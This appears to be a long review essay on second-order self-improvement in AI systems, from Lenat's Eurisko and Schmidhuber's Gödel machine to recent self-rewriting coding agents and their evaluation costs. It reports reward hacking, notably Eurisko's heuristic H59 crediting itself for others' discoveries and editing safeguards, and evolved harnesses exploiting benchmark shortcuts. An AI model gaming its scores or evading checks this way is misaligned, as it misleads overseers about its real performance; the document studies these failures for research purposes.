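The improver is whatever produces and selects the changes to a program. Improvement is second-order, and not just first-order, if the improver changes and the new one does better than the old one would have with the same starting program, tests and amount of computing. Yampolskiy calls this getting "better at getting better". More memory or a faster processor doesn't count under this definition, although either will help almost any system.

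Suppose two searches each start with a score of 100 and gain 1 point in the first round. The first search keeps gaining 1 point per round. The second has an improver that gets 1% better each round, so it gains 1.01 points in the second round, 1.0201 in the third, and so on. After *n* rounds, the first has a score of 100 + *n* and the second has 100 × 1.01<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Round | Fixed gains | Growing gains |
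|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 110.5 |
| 20 | 120 | 122 |
| 50 | 150 | 164.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 270.5 |
| 200 | 300 | 731.6 |
| 500 | 600 | 14,477 |

The second search doesn't get 5% ahead until round 36. If the test is only accurate to within 5% and each round takes a month, nobody could tell the two apart for about three years.

A curve of scores can also mislead. First-order improvement speeds up if someone buys more computers, and second-order improvement can slow down if the improver gets better more slowly than the remaining gains get harder to find. The direct test is to run the old and new improvers side by side from the same starting point.

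### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to name the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. This led AM to the prime numbers. AM kept adding concepts, but its heuristics never changed, and they became less useful as it moved away from the subjects they were written for.

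Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so one heuristic could alter another. It once generalised a much-used heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how well each one worked. One surviving rule, which prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, was a very small example of second-order improvement.

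Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. It changed the fleet at random at first, then turned the lessons of simulated battles into rules that guided later changes, such as choosing designs that are nearly extreme. Most players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had found, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Most of its general heuristics about the game still applied, and the "nearly extreme" rule quickly produced one of the key ships. The second win is better evidence of second-order improvement than the first, because heuristics learned in one search helped with the next.

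But Lenat had gone through the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding ones he liked, so it is unknown how far Eurisko would have got without him. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) gives himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and adds that neither could have won alone.

### Why Eurisko ran out

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were useful heuristics. None of the 11 was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was studying. Whenever Eurisko edited the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug.

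Lenat blames the way the program represented heuristics. AM had worked because it made small changes to very short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a changed definition often described another sensible concept. A heuristic needed much more code, sometimes over a page for its conditions alone, and changing it at random nearly always ruined it. Lenat split heuristics into many small parts with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Useful changes became common again, but Eurisko then needed a new type of part for about every seven heuristics it found. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also conclude that finding new heuristics was much harder than they had expected.

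Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program stalls unless it can use its new concepts to form more. A program that can only combine pairs from 100 starting concepts gets at most 10,000 results from each way of combining them. If it can also combine the results, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each cycle.

AM's most important step failed this test. AM had one rule for when two lists are identical and a looser one for when they have the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE linked the two by replacing every item in a list with the letter T, so that any two lists of five items became the same list of five Ts. Lenat named these lists "numbers", and AM went on to discover arithmetic. But CANONIZE was useful only once, because it could recognise only a few simple ways of grouping lists, and a row of identical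 Ts had no structure left for it to work on.

The two explanations are compatible. Lenat's explains why most changes to a heuristic failed, and Haase's explains why even a successful change might not lead to further progress. The work of testing heuristics was another obstacle. Lenat found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to use the heuristic to make a dozen concepts and then test those.

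### Evolving the variation step

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, drew on Eurisko for a 1987 thesis that applied genetic programming to itself. In ordinary genetic programming a person writes the procedures for mutation and crossover, but in meta-genetic programming those procedures are themselves programs, evolved by a second search that favours the ones producing better offspring. A third search can evolve the second search's procedures, and so on.

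Testing takes far longer at each higher level. Suppose scoring one program takes a second, and judging anything at a higher level requires it to produce and test 1,000 things at the level below. Judging a mutation procedure then takes about 17 minutes, judging a procedure that improves mutation procedures takes about 12 days, and judging something one level higher takes about 32 years.

Schmidhuber's (1987) thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, also included a small working language that could extend itself. Schmidhuber admits that the results showed no concrete cases of self-reference and that the computers of the time were far too weak to make it likely.

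In the 1990s Schmidhuber tried a method that needed less computation, in which a learner changes its own learning rules and occasionally checks whether the changes have increased its rate of reward. Suppose it has earned 10 points an hour overall, 12 an hour since its first change and 11 an hour since its second. The learner undoes the second change because the rate since then is lower than the rate since the first. The check counts all rewards earned after a change, including those from later changes that it made possible. Schmidhuber (2020) reports in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that this worked well in challenging experiments, at a time when computing cost 100,000 times more. The check can still credit a change with a lucky run of rewards that would have come anyway.

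The computer scientist Lee Spector avoided the stack of levels. In autoconstructive evolution, each program both attempts the task and builds its own offspring. Spector's version uses Push, a language designed for genetic programming that can handle code as data. When a program finishes running, any code left on its code stack becomes its child. A program that builds bad children soon has no descendants, so selection for the task also selects, indirectly, for good ways of making offspring. Programs in Avida simply copy themselves, and random mutation usually supplies the changes.

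Early measurements suggest that the way programs make offspring changes a lot during a run, but the measurements don't show that it improves. The PushGP system that Hernandez and colleagues compared with GPT-4o still used a human-designed mutation method.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, in 2003. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help, whereas the designs above judge a change by trying it out.

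The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a set of axioms, which are statements it may assume. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It is possible for a program to contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own code. The machine then works like this:

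1. While the ordinary program runs, a proof searcher looks for pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof about it.
2. It can add a line to a proof only if the line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic.
3. It checks whether the last line says that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. If so, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

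Schmidhuber (2003) proves in *Gödel Machines* that such a rewrite is "globally optimal". Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 12, for a total of 1,200 points, but would delete the proof searcher. If another ten hours of searching would find a rewrite that earns 20 points an hour, waiting would earn 10 × 10 + 90 × 20, or 1,900 points. The required statement about the first rewrite is then false, so the machine can't prove it if its axioms are true. An ordinary search that takes any improvement it finds would have accepted the first rewrite.

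A rewrite's expected utility includes the effects of every later rewrite it leads to, so one proof covers them all. This removes the need for the stack of levels in meta-genetic programming.

However, the guarantee is only that switching is better than waiting, given the axioms and the searcher the machine started with. It doesn't ensure that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

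### Why proofs are hard to come by

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. After trying them all, the searcher doubles their time allowances and starts again. Suppose the right program is 50 bits long and needs 1,000 steps. It gets about one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the running time, so the search takes around 10<sup>18</sup> steps, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second. Mathematicians would still call this search optimal in one sense, because the slowdown stays the same however hard the problem is. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after the original searcher had found a first proof.

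Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement that depends on such a statement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. Particular changes can still be easy to judge. For example, a proof that a rewrite doubles the speed of one subroutine may be short, and the machine needn't calculate the rewrite's exact utility to establish that it is worth making.

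Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite helps, people can't do much either. This seems wrong, because engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but could never prove useful, and natural selection works without proofs.

Another obstacle is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Before approving a successor that will also act on proofs, the machine should ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine must prove that whatever it proves itself is true. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation might be able to prove less than the one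 before. Rewrites that only speed up part of the task program, without changing the proof system, may avoid this problem.

Yampolskiy describes another trap, in which the machine puts off a change forever because making it tomorrow is just as good as making it today. Schmidhuber's paper has an alternative rule that would allow a change even when waiting would be equally good, since it requires only a proof that the change does no harm. However, the machine may then also make changes that gain nothing.

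According to Zhang and colleagues, more recent self-improving agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes on benchmarks instead of relying on proof.

### What stays fixed at the top

If one procedure improves a program and a second procedure improves the first, something has to judge the second. A third procedure could do so, but then something has to judge the third. Yampolskiy credits the researcher Hugo de Garis with identifying this problem. De Garis pointed out that a system has no higher part to judge changes to its top-level structures.

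Each of these designs avoids an infinite regress by keeping some part fixed. In meta-genetic programming, a person writes the fitness function and the top level. Autoconstructive evolution uses a fixed test and a fixed language. The Gödel machine comes closest to having no fixed part, since it can rewrite all of its software. But it can adopt a new utility function only if the old one rates the change as an improvement, so its original goal still governs all later changes.

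A fixed part that produces the changes can easily limit the rest of the system, as AM's unchanging heuristics did, but one that only runs the programs may hardly matter. A general-purpose programming language can express any program, and evolution produced brains even though nearly all living things have used the same genetic code for billions of years.

A fixed evaluator limits improvement in some cases but not others. Langdon's multiplexer puzzle limited it, because a program that solved the puzzle had nothing left to improve. The rules of chess are also fixed, but AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent got stronger whenever it did. A short proof checker can confirm proofs that its author could never have found, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. So a fixed evaluator can be far simpler than the programs it evaluates, as long as it can still distinguish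 better ones from worse ones.

Letting a program also edit its own evaluator isn't clearly an improvement. Lenat's program Eurisko wrote a heuristic, H59, that quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward hacking, and it was hard to prevent because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

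## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Most of Eurisko's changes to longer pieces of code ruined them. Language models can often edit code without breaking it, so since 2023 researchers have built agents that rewrite their own harness. Nearly all of these experiments have four parts:

1. A frozen language model attempts the tasks and writes the edits.
2. The harness around the model is open to editing.
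3. A benchmark scores each new version.
4. A rule decides which versions to keep and which to build on.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) treats the improver as a separate component, alongside the model, the harness and the environment. In some experiments the agent is its own improver. In others a separate program makes the changes but never changes itself, so any improvement is first-order.

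The simplest example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and three colleagues introduced in 2023. Its improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, then uses a language model to look for better versions. Zelikman's group gave the improver its own code to improve, and judged each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The rise is evidence of second-order improvement, because the score measured how well the improver made other programs better. But the process can also make the improver progressively worse, because a model that damages it then uses the damaged version in the next round.

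SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, followed in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as the first coding agent to edit its own full codebase without a separate system to improve it. SICA always builds on its best version so far, which is risky because that version may be one that can't be improved much further.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of every working version instead. Their starting agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files but not parts of them. Each new agent came about like this:

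1. The system picked a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a task the parent had failed and described one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tried 10 benchmark tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and tried 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents then tried another 140.

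The choice of parent favoured agents that scored well and had few children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is:

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has no children, another solves 50% and has four, and the third solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.05, so their chances of becoming the next parent are about 77%, 15% and 7%. Even a poor agent has some chance of being chosen, in case changes to its code eventually produce a better one.

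Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The new agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also tried again if their first attempt changed nothing or changed only the tests. Some made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best, which uses more computing power per task.

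Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

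The run in which the starting agent made every change tests for second-order improvement. It scored 11 percentage points below the full system on SWE-bench, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents. They were also less likely to produce broken ones. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) when the starting agent made every change.

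However, the runs used different amounts of computing. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main comparison runs cost about $10,000. More money might not have closed the gap, because progress with the fixed improver levelled off early. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone, so the SWE-bench gap is suggestive but not conclusive. The Polyglot result is more reliable because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%.

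The improvements partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point when run with either of two Claude models. Some of its changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have.

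### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at programming is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring the correlation between each agent's score and the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's score perfectly predicts its descendants' best score, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot.

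Their remedy is to judge an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants solve only 9 of 30. Agent B solves 4 of 10, and its descendants solve 18 of 30. A scores higher on its own, but its clade has solved 15 of 40 tasks (37.5%) and B's has solved 22 of 40 (55%), so the system is more likely to build on B. A version of this measure that left out the most closely related results correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.78 and 0.63.

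The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents partly at random, favoring agents whose clades (the agent and its descendants) do well. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can quickly stop testing an agent that keeps failing. The older systems test every new agent on a whole batch of tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 task attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA, which got stuck in repeated errors before using half its budget. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The difference in computing time was much clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

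A longer run of 8,000 attempts, using GPT-5 mini, raised the agent's score on the full 500-task benchmark from 53.2% to 61.4%. The evolved agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model, so the search roughly matched expert design on new tasks of a familiar kind.

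This is weaker evidence of second-order improvement than it appears. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a clade may do well because it began with a better harness, even if its members are no better at making changes. Wang and colleagues did not compare their system with one whose improver stays fixed. People also designed the new way of choosing parents, and the agents cannot edit it.

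### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, fixed instructions about coding guide the choice of what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that changes the program, including its own code. People still set in advance how the system chose parents and scored agents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tested them on two other jobs, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. Scores on new tasks rose from 0 to 0.710 for predicting acceptance and from 0.060 to 0.372 for writing reward functions. When the part of the hyperagent that makes changes was kept fixed, the scores were 0 and 0.213. Versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine that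 people had adapted to each job scored 0.590 and 0.348, and their differences from the hyperagents were small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvers had learned anything general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured how far it raised the grading score from zero.

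| What they moved to the new job | Typical gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so everything starts from the original version | 0.000 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the part that makes changes | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is close to the direct test for second-order improvement, and the new improvers did clearly better. They had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked. One note was that an earlier version was too harsh on papers and that its reasoning should be combined with the balance of a later one.

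But the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't grade mathematics. Some of the gain therefore came from fixing a simple fault that the original improver had failed to fix. In a longer comparison, the improvers kept changing for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. So the experience gave hyperagents a head start on a new job, but there is little sign that it raised their final scores. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

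### Better harnesses or more computing?

A harness can also raise a benchmark score by making more attempts at each task or by taking shortcuts that exploit quirks of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of the gain comes from each. They gave the original harness as much computing as the evolved one, then removed any shortcuts they could find in the evolved one. Across 21 cases with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computing for 14%. At most, the remaining third or so is real improvement, since the researchers may have missed some shortcuts.

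The most extreme case involved household chores in a simulator. A harness for a small language model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and scored 100%, but it no longer used the model at all. Instead, it looked up where each kind of object was likely to be and followed fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning.

Results were better on SWE-bench, where real improvement may account for more than half of every clear gain. This makes the Darwin Gödel Machine's results more believable, although Ding and colleagues studied other systems. However, a system that used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no gain on SWE-bench, perhaps because a strong model depends less on its harness.

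*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that evolves its harness with trying each task several times. Every method was allowed five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. With access to the tests, the evolved harnesses averaged 69.7%, barely above the 67.6% of a single attempt with the original harness. Making five independent attempts and keeping any that passed gave 82.0%.

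The evolved harnesses helped little with new tasks, and repeated attempts at one task do nothing to help with the next, though a better harness could stay useful for years. The evolved harnesses did much better at long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. On one set of games, ARC-AGI-3, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% for the same budget.

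### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with safeguards against both problems. The company Weco AI's system, AIDE², has an inner and an outer loop and improves a research agent, which edits code to raise a measurable score.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on three kinds of task: training machine learning models, solving hard optimisation puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent sees a public score for each attempt and continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It then submits one solution for each task. The system scores these solutions on hidden data, and the average score is the agent's grade.

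In the outer loop, another agent reads the code of earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best agent so far. The system grades the new version in the same way and accepts it only if it beats the previous best. A research agent can't raise its grade by spending more, and it never sees the data used for grading. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public scores, so the hidden data changed which versions the system accepted.

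The first research agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an earlier agent. The outer loop used a much more developed version of AIDE, which Weco's staff had built over two years and used in production. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and every research agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The main run lasted eight days without human involvement. The system tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

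### What the accepted changes did

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early idea. The final agent instead divides its effort among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting the code aggressively. Every fifth step, it takes the best solution so far and tries to improve it with a different strategy.

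The final agent also writes shorter prompts. The starting agent put every earlier attempt into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing and sometimes exceeded the model's limit. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on two of the outside benchmarks. When every word costs money, shorter prompts can allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

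Some of the changes did little or nothing. One rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, never changed a choice in the later tests. Another change repaired a script that quit a whole task if a single test case failed. The repair may have raised the grade slightly without making the agent better at research.

### The spacing of the changes

The system accepted rewrites 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Five of the seven came in the first half of the run, and the last 14 rewrites brought no improvement. In two repeat runs, it accepted only two and four rewrites.

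These counts are weak evidence of steady progress, because luck alone could produce similar ones. If 100 equally good agents got slightly different grades by chance, one would expect about four new records after the first grade, most of them early on. The three runs of AIDE² averaged 4.3 new records. A lucky grade can also set a false record that later agents have to beat.

The results on outside benchmarks are better evidence, because they had no influence on which rewrites the system kept. ALE-Bench uses optimisation puzzles from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses machine learning research projects. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving the core of a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the run. The table shows each score with its standard error.

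| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After rewrite 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the run produced real improvements. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the two agents' results are too close to tell which is better. The weather result comes from three attempts at a single task, but both evolved agents achieved nearly the same large gain every time. The human-built agent achieved a comparable gain at most once.

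The agent made most of its progress early. By rewrite 47 it had made nearly all of its gain on three of the benchmarks and about 70% of its gain on ALE-Bench. The last two accepted changes helped with ALE-Bench but made no clear difference on the other benchmarks.

The final harness also helped other models, although not equally. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the starting harness. Both had a budget of $20 per attempt. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

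### Whether the new agent was a better improver

In the main run, the human-built agent made every rewrite and never changed itself. All seven accepted changes were therefore first-order improvements, although Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement. They used a separate "ignition test" to check whether a discovered agent was better at running the outer loop.

Srikanth and colleagues used the agent discovered at rewrite 47 as the improver in three runs and the human-built agent in another three. Every run started from the same research agent and tried 50 rewrites. The average final grades were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites, and the human-built one after about 40. The researchers consider three runs too few to show that the discovered agent was faster,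 but more runs would have cost too much.

The test therefore neither shows second-order improvement nor rules it out. All six runs may also have been approaching the highest grade that Gemini 3 Flash can reach with any harness, since the main run ended at almost the same grade, 0.778. If so, a better improver could show its advantage only by reaching that grade sooner.

The discovered agent did at least as well as the human-built one on all the outside benchmarks, but it was not clearly better at making improvements. This is consistent with the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, which found that an agent's score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do.

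### Eight days and two years

Comparing AIDE²'s eight days with the two years people took is unfair to the people in several ways, so the ratio of about 90 doesn't show that AIDE² improves agents 90 times as fast as they do.

The eight-day run depended on human work. It started from a simplified version of an agent that people had designed, and its improver came from the same two years that the comparison counts as human development time.

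The people were also building a product that had to work reliably for customers, while AIDE² only had to raise a grade. Srikanth and colleagues say that the discovered agents are complex and hard to interpret, and may be difficult to put into production. The people also didn't have Claude Opus 4.7 for most of those two years, since Anthropic released it in April 2026. A fairer comparison would give a team of engineers the same starting agent, models, tests and budget for eight days.

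The ratio also can't be projected forward, because most of the gains came in the first half of the run. The grade rose at about 4.6 million darwins, more than seven times the fastest rate in Perreault's collection of artefacts, but eight days is too short for that figure to mean much. The experiment does show that an automated search can match or beat a good human-built harness within days when people supply the starting point, the improver and the tests.

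### Changing the model as well

A frozen model limits what any harness can achieve, so some researchers let the improver change the model's weights too. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After each round, Claude could rewrite the harness or train the model further by reinforcement learning. It generally began with the harness and switched to training the model when progress stalled.

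One task was to choose the right criminal charge from 191, given a description of a case in Chinese. Changes to the harness raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mainly by adding and tuning a conventional text classifier. Training the model to write better classifiers raised accuracy to 70.1%. However, the training rewarded programs for their results on the same cases used for the final score, so part of the last gain may not carry over to new cases. Changing the weights as well as the harness also gave better results on the other two tasks, which were to speed up a program for graphics chips and to clean up biological data.

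All of this is first-order improvement, since Claude stayed the same throughout and the model it trained never took over its job.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights, without a separate system to improve it. The agent acts in an environment, as a robot does, using a model with 27 billion weights. It studied records of its own behaviour and found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps on some tasks. It traced the habit to one pattern of activity in its network and weakened that pattern with a small change to a single layer. The change was still in place several nights later. Agents with smaller models found no edit that lasted.

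The model being edited also looks for the next edit, so an edit could improve the agent's ability to find later ones. But the agent kept only one edit and rejected the rest, and one success isn't enough to show whether it made the next one easier to find.

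## How testing limits the pace of improvement

A language model can generate a change to a program in minutes. Testing whether the change helps usually takes much longer, because the new version has to work through a set of tasks, and for some kinds of work a person has to judge the results. The time needed for testing therefore limits how quickly a search can move from one generation to the next.

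### What it costs to test a change

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) measured the cost of each step in SIFT, a system that builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve coding agents.

| Step | Cost | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write a change | $0.12 | 0.19 |
| Have a judging model compare the new agent with ten others | $0.44 | 0.04 |
| Try the new agent on 50 tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 |

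Without the judging model, the 50 tasks use 98% of the money and 93% of the processor time. An agent that wrote changes instantly would save only about 7% of the processor time. Writing changes that are more likely to work would help far more, as would making the tests faster, which one agent in AI4AI-Bench did.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that improves agents and their evaluators together. In three runs, writing the changes accounted for about a fifth of the cost of running the models. In runs on long programming tasks, it accounted for 3 or 4%, and nearly all the rest was spent on testing agents.

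SIFT's judging model reads the code of two agents and predicts which is more likely to do well, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. SIFT combines these predictions into a ranking with a formula like those chess federations use. It can then build on a promising agent while that agent's tests are still running.

The best agent from a search without a judge solved 29.8% of the tasks in Polyglot, a set of programming exercises that the Darwin Gödel Machine also used. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the best agent solved 35.1%, and three repeat searches gave results between 32.0% and 35.6%. Most of the time saved came from running edits and tests in parallel, which doesn't need a judge.

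The judge was most useful for choosing the final agent. On Terminal-Bench, Fu and colleagues took the agents that looked best at the end of two searches and ran each three more times on the full benchmark.

| Agent | Score during the search (50 tasks) | Average of three full tests (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 36% | 36.7% |
| Highest score in the same search | 38% | 28.1% |
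| Highest score in a search without a judge | 38% | 29.2% |

The two agents with the highest scores turned out to be no better than the starting agent. The main addition to one of them was a routine for checking its own answers, which was off by default. The judge noted from the code that the routine "likely does nothing on default runs".

But a judge can also be wrong. GPT-5, a weaker judge, ranked the whole set of agents about as well as GPT-5.4 did, but it ordered pairs among its own top five correctly only half the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.4 was also more capable than the model inside the agents, so SIFT needed fewer tests partly because it used the judgement of a stronger outside model.

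### How many tasks a small gain takes

Suppose two agents each solve about half of the tasks they try, and one is really 2 percentage points better. If each agent tries *n* different tasks, the standard error of the difference (the typical error due to chance) is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = √(0.5 / *n*)

A difference of 2 points equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.01, which requires *n* = 5,000 tasks per agent. At SIFT's price of 12 cents a task, comparing the two agents would cost $1,200, or 10,000 times as much as writing the change. Even with that many tasks, a real lead of 2 points would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 10,000 tasks per agent.

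Giving both agents the same tasks, called pairing, lowers these numbers because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If the agents get different results on 10% of the tasks, the 5,000 falls to about 1,000. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which would reduce the 5,000 to about 2,500. Two versions of the same agent often differ on fewer tasks than two different models do, so pairing can help them more.

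Language models also give different answers when they repeat a task, and averaging several attempts at each task reduces this source of error. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points before the difference is convincing without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Extra attempts take as much computation as new tasks would, so averaging is mainly useful when tasks are scarce.

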